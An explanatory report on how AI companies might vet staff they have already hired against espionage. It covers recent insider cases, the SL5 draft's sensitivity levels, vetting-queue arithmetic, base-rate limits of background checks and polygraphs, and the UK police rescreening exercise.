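# Vetting an AI company's research staff after they have been hired

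## What retroactive vetting is and why AI companies face it

Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances, contacts and conduct to decide whether to trust them with sensitive access. It usually happens before hiring. Retroactive vetting applies the same checks to people who already held their jobs when the checks became required.

The companies that build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, hired most of their researchers without the checks that governments run on people who guard state secrets. Those researchers now handle training methods, chip designs and model weights that foreign governments and competitors would like to have. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies are therefore under pressure to find out more about people they have employed for years.

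### What a check consists of

The most basic part of vetting is checking that the person is who they claim to be. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them, as Constantin reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). Anyone hired under a false identity in an earlier year would now be among the existing staff.

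Criminal and financial records come next. Debts matter because they can give someone a motive to sell secrets, or give an outsider leverage over them. Interviews follow, with the person and with people who know them, along with questions about foreign contacts. A US security clearance investigation can go back to the age of 18 and include visits to neighbours, according to Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*. Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, said the job is very easy when a new hire has never left the country, but few AI laboratories could fill a research team with such people.

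The last part is monitoring, which has no end date because, according to Kelly, people change once they are inside. A relationship may break down, money may run short, or someone may come to resent the organisation after seeing how it really works. Organisations with sensitive work therefore have to assume that the first check may have failed and that an insider is already there. Some repeat the full check at intervals (reinvestigation), and some use software to monitor public and financial records between checks (continuous vetting). Monitoring what people do on the company's own systems is a separate activity, usually done by an insider-risk team, and can reveal things that no records search would.

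After a check, someone has to decide whether the findings justify full access, limited access or none, a step called adjudication. This decision is fairly easy when the person is an applicant, because the company can hire someone else. A current employee already has access, and will still know what they have read if the company dismisses them. Their colleagues will notice if the company removes them from a project. They often hold unvested shares, which become theirs only if they stay, so refusing a check could cost them a great deal of money. Employment law may also give them protections that an applicant lacks.

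Vetting existing staff has one advantage over vetting applicants, because the company already has a record of their work. A company that has employed someone for four years probably knows more about their reliability than a screening firm could find out in a week, although it may know nothing about their debts or who is sending them messages.

### Insiders who were already in post

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, developed control software for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, recruited one of its employees to hand over the source code, according to Lyons's *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). American Superconductor lost over a billion dollars in market value and shrank from more than nine hundred employees to under three hundred. Lyons, formerly of the CIA, co-founded an organisation that helps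 companies resist economic espionage, so he has an interest in alarming examples. But the Justice Department won a conviction against Sinovel, and the case is a very clear example of an outsider recruiting a current employee to act against their company.

The leading AI case involves Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department, he took over 2,000 pages of confidential documents about Google's AI infrastructure to benefit China. IANS reported in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) that an FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. Lyons puts the number of counts at fourteen and says the material included designs for the sixth generation of Google's in-house AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit.

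Lyons also testified that Ding openly pitched the stolen designs to investors in China as his own company's selling point. A check before hiring could not have found this, because Ding had not yet stolen the designs, but a later check of his outside business interests might have. Lyons is pessimistic, though, about how much an employer can find out. No law requires foreign entities to disclose their part in state talent-recruitment programmes, and he says a technology company hiring an engineer has no way of knowing whether a programme tied to China's military is paying that engineer a second salary.

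The OpenAI case is unresolved. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, had been an engineer there since July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI personnel found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say that cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and ID (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, 2026). Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). His lawyer called the arrest a surprise and said that Alfozan was proud to work at OpenAI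 (Forlini, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*, 2026).

Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. His lawyer wrote in a court filing that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence of that or of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors reply that they are still investigating, including what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files on his computer. He left jail on a $1 million bond in late November. Prosecutors want the court to revoke his release, and IANS gave the hearing date as 3 December.

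Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. One message, sent in May 2026, ten months into his job, told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). If that is right, the contact began before OpenAI hired him and continued while he worked there. An interviewer who asked about foreign contacts, at hiring or a year later, would have learned of it only if he answered candidly. Ordinary background checks do not cover private messages, and discussing a job in one's own country is not unlawful.

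Someone found the device about two days after it was installed, by OpenAI's estimate. The researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) saw the case as a reason for tighter controls on what employees can access, which is a different remedy from vetting. Both Ding and Alfozan were engineers, and Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team, so a vetting programme limited to people with "researcher" in their job title could have missed them both.

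Spies seem to be approaching current staff more often, though the evidence is weak. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which spies feign romantic interest, had almost doubled within a year, according to IANS's summary of a New York Times investigation. One engineer in Google's AI division said that a woman approached him at a New York gym and claimed to come from near his small home town. He reported her, and later heard that she was most likely a spy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all issued advice to staff this year, including not to drink alone in hotel bars.

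### Staff warnings and insider-risk hiring

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), AsiaOne's version of a November 2026 Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that staff began raising concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and took them to top leaders and the board. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about these concerns.

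They complained mainly about how much everyone could see. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The complexity of the code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for employees to look up which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

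OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. It also says that it invests heavily in security against insiders. In August, according to one of the sources, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an obvious interest in its own version, but by both accounts many people could read a lot of the code. The more people who can reach sensitive material, the more people a company has to vet, and under the arrangement the sources describe, that means nearly everyone who writes code.

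Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring people to watch for insider threats. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence functions in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000.

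These numbers are small and mix two kinds of work. Among the job adverts described in 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) are one for an Anthropic threat-intelligence engineer, who tracks outside hacking groups, and one for an Anthropic internal-risk investigator, who looks first at the company's own people, then at data and infrastructure. The investigator reads security logs and, where necessary, conducts sensitive interviews with employees. OpenAI advertised for a similar insider-risk investigator in early 2024 and asked for at least three years' experience. It now asks for at least eight years and a US government security clearance.

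### What is public about checks on current staff

Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. This leaves open whether the vetting covers people who joined before it began. Anthropic also warns in its listing documents that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. That risk is a reason to vet current staff, but the warning doesn't show that the company does so.

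Most of the publicly known measures restrict access. OpenAI has been reducing the number of employees who can see sensitive information, a practice it calls "information tenting", according to Futurism. It has also installed turnstiles and divided its offices into areas with different entry rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures limit the damage any one person can do without requiring questions about that person's debts or relatives.

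Companies do investigate individual employees when they suspect something. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers after a leak inquiry. According to 虎嗅网, citing foreign press reports, the company's security team accessed their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three deny leaking. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. Vetting differs from such an inquiry because it applies to everyone in a given job, whether or not they are under suspicion. Staff who have seen an inquiry like this may not make that distinction when their employer proposes vetting.

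AI companies also face growing pressure to vet staff from three outside sources. The first is SL5, a proposed security standard meant to protect against the most capable state attackers. The second is a June 2026 export order that affects foreign staff. The third is NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same month, which offers government help with personnel vetting to AI companies that want it.

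### Three ways to treat incumbents

A company that introduces vetting can exempt its existing employees, which is known as grandfathering. This costs little and doesn't require their consent. In a fast-growing company, the unvetted share of the workforce also shrinks quickly, which looks like progress. But the exempt employees have been there longest, so they tend to have the widest access and know the most. They also leave slowly. If 15 per cent of them leave each year, just over half remain after four years.

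A second way is to set a deadline for checking everyone, or everyone whose job gives them a certain level of access. Only this gives the company a date after which it can say that nobody unvetted can reach, for instance, the model weights. But checking so many people at once creates a backlog, and the company has to decide who may keep working in the meantime under provisional access, meaning limited access with extra safeguards. Employees also have to decide whether to consent at about the same time, while rival laboratories are hiring. The checks have to include executives, who may be the hardest to make comply. A security recruiter quoted by 虎嗅网 said that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like.

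The third way is to check people when they change role or ask for new access. This spreads the work out, and it is easier to question someone who wants something than someone who only wants to carry on as before. But it is slow. If one in five incumbents moved each year at random, about half would still be unchecked after three years. In practice moves aren't random, because someone who already has all the access they want can avoid a check by staying put, and someone planning a theft would have good reason to do so.

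Tenting could close much of that gap. If a company withdraws everyone's access to the material and makes people apply to get it back, it can check each applicant. Whether OpenAI does this is not public. A company can also combine the approaches by setting a deadline for checking staff who can access the weights and checking everyone else when they move within the company. Under any approach, a single check becomes outdated. A check when Alfozan joined OpenAI could not have found the May 2026 message that prosecutors cite, because it was sent later.

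## Sorting existing jobs into access tiers

A company that wants to vet its current staff has to decide how deeply to check each person. Governments first sort jobs into access tiers by how much harm someone could do with each job's access, then give everyone in a tier the same kind of check. To do the same, an AI company would have to list what needs protecting, find out who can reach it now, rate each job, set the depth of check for each rating, and decide what access people keep while their checks are pending.

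### Assets first, then people

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers other assets besides model weights. These include research and software that would help an adversary build a comparable model, the data that goes into a model (which someone could poison), and its outputs (which someone could use to train an imitation). The standard is meant to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft, so a job can be sensitive even if the person doing it never reads anything secret.

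One contributor to the standard's tier system, who posts on Hacker News as luiscosio, described it as a practical clearance system for a laboratory's assets. The laboratory labels its weights, training data, test sets and deployment settings by sensitivity. The label determines who can open the asset, where it can run, what the laboratory logs, and whether two people have to act together.

Next, the company should use its permission records to map who can reach each asset, because job titles are a poor guide. The map should include people who can grant access to themselves or others, even if they have never opened the weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists vendors with access to information and extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes an attacker could use, so the map also has to cover contractors and backups. If usage logs show that someone with permission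 to read the weights hasn't done so for a year, the company can probably withdraw the permission without disrupting their work.

### How the US government rates a job

US agencies call this step position designation. *Designation of National Security Positions* (2015), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agency heads to place each national security position at one of three sensitivity levels, based on the damage its holder could do. The levels are Noncritical-Sensitive (significant or serious damage), Critical-Sensitive (exceptionally grave damage) and Special-Sensitive ("inestimable" damage). Nobody can measure the difference between the last two, but the regulation lists many examples. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, from the offices that oversee US intelligence (ODNI) and the federal workforce (OPM), also require agencies to use a common rating tool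 for all positions, including military and contractor ones.

Some of the examples fit an AI company well. A job can be Critical-Sensitive without access to classified information if the holder has unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, which may be proprietary, and disclosing it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The weights of a very capable model could plausibly qualify. The same level covers senior managers of key programmes and people who decide on other people's clearances, so a company that copied the list would put many of its executives and its vetting staff near the top.

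Several examples depend on whether the person could act alone. Critical-Sensitive jobs include those whose holders could compromise nuclear weapons designs alone, or tamper with critical infrastructure alone and without detection. If an operation needs two people's approval, neither can carry it out alone, so there is a case for rating their jobs lower. A company can therefore reduce the number of high-rated jobs by changing what the jobs allow, without first learning anything new about the people in them.

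The federal government has already sorted jobs this way while people held them. The 2015 rule gave agencies 24 months to reassess every position it covered. If a job moved up and needed a deeper investigation, the agency had to start it within 14 working days and decide whether the jobholder could keep their sensitive duties in the meantime. In comments that the OPM published with the final rule, one agency objected that starting every investigation so quickly could add substantial costs. The time limit stayed, but agencies can ask for an extension if they are severely short of staff or money. The reassessment rule sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so an agency can start every one on time and still build up a long backlog.

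An AI company would have less earlier vetting to build on than a government agency. Federal rules require a background investigation of people entering government employment, so a civil servant whose job moved to a higher tier would usually have been checked before. Many AI researchers have had only the checks an ordinary employer runs.

### The five Sensitivity Levels in the SL5 draft

The SL5 standard adapts the federal approach to AI companies. Its name comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defined five levels of security for AI developers, with SL5 the highest. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include security staff from AI companies, wrote the standard. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, and no company has to follow it.

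The draft assigns every position in the company to one of five Sensitivity Levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to custody of the model weights at level 5. The company reviews each rating every year and whenever a job's duties or access change significantly.

| Level | Check | Duties | Rescreening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure form, baseline checks | Standard non-disclosure agreement; acknowledging monitoring | Every 18 months |
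| 2 | Disclosure form, graduated checks | As level 1 | Increasingly often from level 2 to level 4 |
| 3 | Disclosure form, graduated checks | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | As above |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also giving notice of travel; acknowledging the two-person rule | As above |
| 5 | As level 4 | Also special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving | Every 13 months |

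The draft calls the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the long questionnaire that the US government gives to people in national security positions. A company would ask similar questions but could check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether a company could meet their standard without government help.

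Everyone fills in the form, including people at level 1, which seems excessive for someone with no access to anything sensitive. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes much less vetting at the lowest tier. Most foreign staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous weapons knowledge would face questions about their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the most rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

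The rescreening intervals also differ less than one might expect, at 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and 13 for the most sensitive. The federal minimum for national security positions without classified access is one rescreening every five years. A company of 3,000 that rescreened everyone at the slowest rate in the draft would have to process about 167 people a month. Most of those checks would be light, but someone would still have to read the forms. The draft also adds monitoring between rescreenings. This ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to close monitoring of a custodian's activity on restricted systems. A warning sign can lead the company to suspend someone's access.

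The draft's personnel rules don't deal separately with existing staff. They require a company to screen people before authorising their access, so on a strict reading all unvetted staff would lose access on the day the company adopted the standard. The company can avoid this by granting provisional access, which the draft allows during vetting if the company adds compensating controls. Thiergart and colleagues leave those controls and the detailed definitions of the levels to a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework of November 2025.

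### What people may do while they wait

US federal rules are more lenient towards incumbents than towards new appointees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of public trust positions and investigative requirements* lets someone stay in a public-trust job, such as one with control over financial records, if the government raises the job's risk level. Any deeper investigation should begin within 14 days. For national security jobs, the agency decides case by case whether the incumbent keeps their sensitive duties.

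A new appointee to a Special-Sensitive job, by contrast, can't start until the investigation is complete. For a Critical-Sensitive job an agency can waive the wait in an emergency, but only after the person has completed the questionnaire, the investigation has begun and the FBI has checked their fingerprints. The difference is probably meant to avoid interrupting work that someone is already doing, since apart from having a work record, an unvetted incumbent is no safer than an unvetted newcomer with the same access.

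An AI company could vet its existing staff in two stages, as federal agencies do with new people. ODNI and OPM let an agency make a preliminary decision once investigators have completed the "high-yield" record checks for that tier, which are the ones most likely to turn something up. The agency makes its final decision only after the full investigation. An AI company could check identity, criminal records and business ownership for everyone with sensitive access in the first few weeks, then do the slower interviews. Anyone whose quick check raised a serious question would lose access immediately, and everyone else would continue under restrictions.

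The most obvious restriction is the two-person rule in the SL5 draft. Two authorised people must approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for operations on the weights at least one must be a level 5 custodian. The company should enforce this technically, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider the rule particularly important because private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. The rule would also let an incumbent keep working while waiting to be vetted, as long as a vetted colleague approves each operation.

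On the first day, though, no colleagues have been vetted, so the company has to check a small group of custodians before the rule can work for anyone else. That group has to be large enough to cover nights, holidays and illness. It would make sense to start with the people who administer access, since they could otherwise undo the restrictions on everyone else.

Provisional access also needs an end date, because staff who keep all their previous access with no deadline for the check are in effect exempt from it.

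### A queue of 900 people

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, 900 of whom can access the model weights, and can complete 20 deep checks a month. A first round of vetting everyone with access would take 45 months, and the average person would wait almost two years.

At 20 checks a month, the company would never finish vetting all 900 people, because the SL5 draft requires people at level 5 to be rescreened every 13 months. The first 20 would come due again while most of their colleagues were still waiting for a first check. If rescreening takes as much work as the original check, the company can keep at most 260 people up to date (20 × 13), or 520 if it takes half as much. Either way, hundreds of people would always be unvetted or overdue.

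Suppose the company reduces access first. It withdraws unused permissions and moves staff who only need to run the model onto a system that doesn't let them copy it. The table shows what happens if 300, 150 or 120 people still have direct access.

| People with direct access | Months for the first round at 20 checks a month | Checks a month needed to finish in six months | Rescreenings a month afterwards |
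|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 45, if rescreening is ignored | 150 | 69 |
| 300 | 15, if rescreening is ignored | 50 | 23 |
| 150 | 7.5 | 25 | 12 |
| 120 | 6 | 20 | 9 |

Even 300 people is too many, because they would need 23 rescreenings a month and the company can do only 20 checks. The system works with 150 people, who need 12 rescreenings a month after the first round. If 15 per cent of the group leave each year, the company needs about two more checks a month for their replacements, which leaves six for people who change jobs and for cases that need a second look.

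Cutting the list also reduces risk more than proportionally, because fewer people are waiting and each waits less time. With 900 people in the queue, the first round involves about 20,000 person-months of unvetted access (an average wait of 22.5 months each). With 150 people, a sixth as many, it involves about 560 person-months, a thirty-sixth as much.

The SL5 Task Force wants US laboratories to be able to reach its standard within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. At 20 checks a month, a company could vet 60 to 120 people in that time. If it needs more custodians than that, it has to start vetting well before it decides, or pay for more investigators. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies can't add secure buildings and specialised hardware at short notice, and on these numbers much the same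 is true of a vetted workforce.

Most of the 750 people who lose direct access still need a lighter check for whatever else they can reach. Some may also have already copied things, which withdrawing their permissions doesn't undo. To look for this, the company would have to go through old access logs, which is a different job from vetting and needs different people.

### Narrow the access, or vet everyone who has it?

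The case for vetting everyone is that it doesn't disrupt research, because people keep their current tools and the company doesn't have to rebuild its systems around new access boundaries. Rebuilding takes a lot of engineering work, as OpenAI's reported transfer of engineers to security infrastructure suggests.

Narrowing is also much less useful for protecting ideas. According to a RAND report on algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress, a company can centralise and secure its weights, but insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. For the many people who hold such insights, the best a company can do is probably a moderate check combined with duties like those at level 3 of the SL5 draft, such as reporting foreign contacts.

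The queue for vetting and the fallibility of vetting are both strong reasons to narrow access to the weights before vetting staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are particularly hard to catch. Limits on access work against spies who have passed every check, and against outsiders who have stolen an honest employee's password, which vetting does nothing to prevent.

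Experts also seem to rate hardware protections above staff vetting. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research to rank possible security projects. For importance, hardware that protects weights and code while a model is running came fourth, tamper-resistant modules for storing weights came eighth, and staff vetting was not in the top ten. Enhanced background checks did come tenth for cost-effectiveness, and the paper calls for several clearance levels that govern access to systems and weights, so it treats vetting and access controls as complementary. The panel was small, and three of the paper's authors work for a security company that could profit from some of the recommendations, though the disclosure statement doesn't list vetting among them.

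Federal agencies may warn employees that their job is about to move to a higher tier, so that they have time to complete the forms. If an AI company announced a vetting programme while 900 people could still copy the weights, it would also be warning anyone who planned to steal them. Withdrawing unnecessary access before the announcement would leave far fewer people able to copy them.

The main objection to narrowing access is that it slows research. The SL5 draft would put the most sensitive weights in isolated systems called Weight Enclaves, and any training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internal workings that needs direct access to those weights would have to happen there. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. The company would have to test and sign every program first, so a researcher might have to wait for approval after changing a single line. Large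 transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. Nevo, who wants the US to develop the means to reach this level of security, acknowledges that a company that on its own invests heavily in it is at a competitive disadvantage.

Most researchers need to use the model but don't need to be able to take a copy of it. Nevo suggests hardened interfaces that limit how much data can leave and how fast. The SL5 draft also allows quick experiments outside the enclaves, on a wider isolated network where researchers can run code that hasn't been through full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment. Vetting everyone would also hinder research, since 900 people would have to sit for interviews and many would spend years under provisional restrictions.

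This is convincing for people who run evaluations or build products on top of a model. It is weaker for people who fine-tune models or study their internals, because the draft puts their work inside the enclaves. How much research would slow down depends on how many such people a company has and how quickly it can approve their code. A company could find out by moving one team first and comparing that team's output before and after.

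The draft also has a problem that would undo much of the benefit. People can use the wider network only from physically secured areas called Red Zones, and only someone with level 5 clearance may enter one unescorted. Everyone else, including people at level 4, needs a level 5 holder with them continuously. As written, a researcher who works on the wider network but never touches the weights would need either the deepest vetting or a permanent escort. In the example, if the 750 people who lost direct access kept working there, each of the 150 custodians would have to escort five colleagues all day, or the queue for level 5 vetting would return to 900. The draft describes level 5 as a tier for weight custodians, so this is probably unintended. One fix would be to require level 5 only for the enclaves and let people with level 4 clearance work unescorted in the rest of the Red Zone.

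## What background checks can detect in a serving workforce

Most known insiders turned against their employer after joining it, as Martin and Mercer note in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). A check on existing staff therefore has to look for changes since they were hired, as well as anything the company missed at the time.

Martin and Mercer also warn that many personnel security practices have little evidence to support them. Some of the best data come from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon research office that keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. The database covers only cases that became public, and spies who were never caught may differ from those it includes.

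### Records and money

A criminal-record search finds arrests and convictions in the places it covers. A US search will usually miss offences committed abroad, where many AI researchers spent their early adult lives. A search on a current employee can reveal events the employer never heard about, such as an arrest last year. Court and company registers can reveal a bankruptcy, a lawsuit or an undeclared business registered in the employee's own name. Most people, including many spies, have no such records, so a clean result is only weak evidence of loyalty.

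Financial checks have a stronger basis. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people who had committed espionage or related offences since 1947. A third reportedly had trouble with debt before they began, and 21 per cent showed unexplained wealth while spying. The true shares may be higher, because Herbig relied on published accounts, which often leave out such details.

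A credit report would reveal most debts, but not cash or a foreign bank account. And many spies have no secret income to find. Of the 67 offenders who began after 1989, 68 per cent received no payment. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years out of conviction and took no money. He came from a wealthy family, so their luxury flat and sailing boat had an innocent explanation.

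Unexplained wealth would be especially hard to spot at an AI company. Some researchers hold shares worth millions of dollars, so spending that would seem odd for a naval radio operator seems normal for them. Serious debt might stand out more, for the same reason.

### Interviews and the work record

Benjamin Bishop, a retired US Army officer working for a defence contractor in Hawaii, had to declare his contacts with foreign nationals. He was having an affair with a Chinese graduate student and giving her classified information. According to Herbig, he changed her name on his forms to a masculine version of it. An interviewer who relied on those forms would have seen no sign of the affair. Asking staff about foreign contacts still has some value, because a false answer is a clear breach once someone discovers it and may be easier to prove than spying.

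Colleagues can describe changes that an employee would rather hide. Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (2002) found that a quarter of 150 American spies had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they decided to spy. Some spies were caught because colleagues reported them, but others continued spying because their colleagues were reluctant to do so.

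This reluctance is common. In a 1994 national survey, respondents split evenly between those who would report a colleague's security violation at once and those who would first tell the colleague to stop. In later PERSEREC focus groups, participants said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly connected to security. An interviewer will therefore probably learn more by asking whether anyone has seen a colleague take restricted files home than by asking about drinking or a troubled marriage.

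The employer also has the person's work record, but good work is weak evidence of loyalty. A spy has good reason to do the job well, because promotion brings more access. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years and rose to become the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

Broken rules and unusual computer activity are more useful parts of the record. A 2006 Carnegie Mellon University study, which Herbig summarises, compared spies with people who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. Many had done things on those systems that could have alerted the organisation, and the organisation often ignored or missed their rule violations. A review of access logs may therefore be more useful for vetting a current employee than another criminal-record search.

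### Foreign ties

In Herbig and Wiskoff's PERSEREC study of 150 spies, a foreign intelligence service had recruited two-fifths of those with relatives, close contacts or business interests abroad, compared with 6 per cent of the others. These figures show how people with foreign ties became spies, but because everyone in the comparison was a spy, they don't show how likely an employee with foreign ties is to become one. To estimate that, a researcher would also need to count the loyal employees with foreign ties.

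Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies but about 4 per cent of the US population. This is a warning sign, although a better comparison would be with people who had access to secrets, among whom the share of naturalised citizens may be different. Still, 83 per cent of the spies were born American. The database contains only US citizens, so it can't show whether foreign nationals at an AI company are more or less likely to spy than their American colleagues.

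Foreign ties are also common in AI. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. If the same proportion held at a company with 2,000 staff, a check that flagged foreign birth or education would flag about 1,400 people.

US arms-export rules use a narrower test, "substantive contacts", which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Read literally, it would still catch someone who phones their parents in Shanghai every week. For existing staff, it is probably more useful to ask about new developments, such as an unexpected job offer, a paid trip, or an old friend who has become curious about their work. These questions depend on honest answers, but an honest employee who is being cultivated without realising it could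 answer them and may be glad to be asked.

### Two agents among 2,000 staff

Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of whom are working for a foreign government. It runs a check that catches half of all agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. On average, the check will flag one agent and about 100 loyal employees, so each person flagged has about a 1 per cent chance of being an agent. The other agent will be among the about 1,900 people who pass.

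The check wrongly flags 5 per cent of loyal staff. Because loyal employees outnumber agents a thousand to one, even this small error rate means that it flags far more loyal employees than agents. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For half the people flagged to be agents, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent without catching fewer agents.

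A second check of the same accuracy, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would cut the 100 false alarms to five, but it would also have a 50% chance of wrongly clearing the one agent on the list.

Looking for several warning signs at once still flags far more loyal employees than spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of the spies they studied had at least one of the problems listed in the US guidelines for deciding on clearances, such as financial trouble or foreign influence. Suppose one loyal employee in ten also has such a problem. Flagging everyone who has one would then pick out about 200 loyal people and one or two spies. Herbig and Wiskoff also conclude that these problems can't predict spying by themselves, because they are common among people with clearances and spying is rare.

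A flag can still justify a closer look, but the company needs enough investigators to follow it up. This is another reason to reduce the number of people with access before vetting. If 900 people can copy the model weights, a check that wrongly flags 5 per cent of them produces about 45 false alarms. With 150 people, it produces seven or eight, and a small team could investigate each one properly.

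### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Lying can change these responses, but so can fear of a false accusation. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the base-rate problem with 10,000 imaginary government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is better than the research gives reason to expect. The examiner can set the threshold for failing high or low.

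| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the strict setting, investigators have to clear 200 loyal employees for every spy they find. The lenient setting flags far fewer people but misses most of the spies. In a company of 2,000 with two spies, the strict setting would flag about 320 loyal people and the lenient one about eight.

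Real screening is probably less accurate than this. The Council estimated accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four of them imitated screening. Whether someone took a particular file home yesterday has a clear answer, but screening questions are vaguer, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. A researcher who has spent ten years chatting at conferences might not know whether they have.

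The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Council reports evidence that truthful people can respond in ways that look like deception if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already suspect them. At a company worried about Chinese espionage, Chinese-born staff might fit both descriptions.

Polygraphs have sometimes helped catch spies. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and didn't pass a routine test in October 1995. Investigators then looked into his travel and finances, and arrested him in November 1996. But spies can train for the test. Herbig reports that Montes and Marta Velazquez, the friend who had recruited her, practised taking polygraphs in Cuba in 1985. The Council considered such countermeasures a potentially serious threat, particularly from major adversaries with the money and motive to teach them.

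The Council concluded that the polygraph isn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. It thought testing might still deter some people and lead others to confess, because they believe it works, but recommended that agencies treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The Energy Department's programme, which had covered more than 20,000 employees, later shrank to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Most AI companies couldn't run such a programme, since US law bars most private employers from screening staff this way.

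### Rechecking 307,000 police staff

In January 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British policing, asked every force to prepare its personnel data for a check against the Police National Database. The database combines local records on crime, custody, child protection and domestic abuse, and also holds police intelligence, which can include allegations that never reached a court. The council's *Results published in policing's largest integrity screening project* (2024) reports that the exercise covered 307,452 officers, staff and volunteers. Forces referred 461 of them to a senior officer or manager responsible for conduct.

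| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | 9 |
| Disciplinary investigation | 88 |
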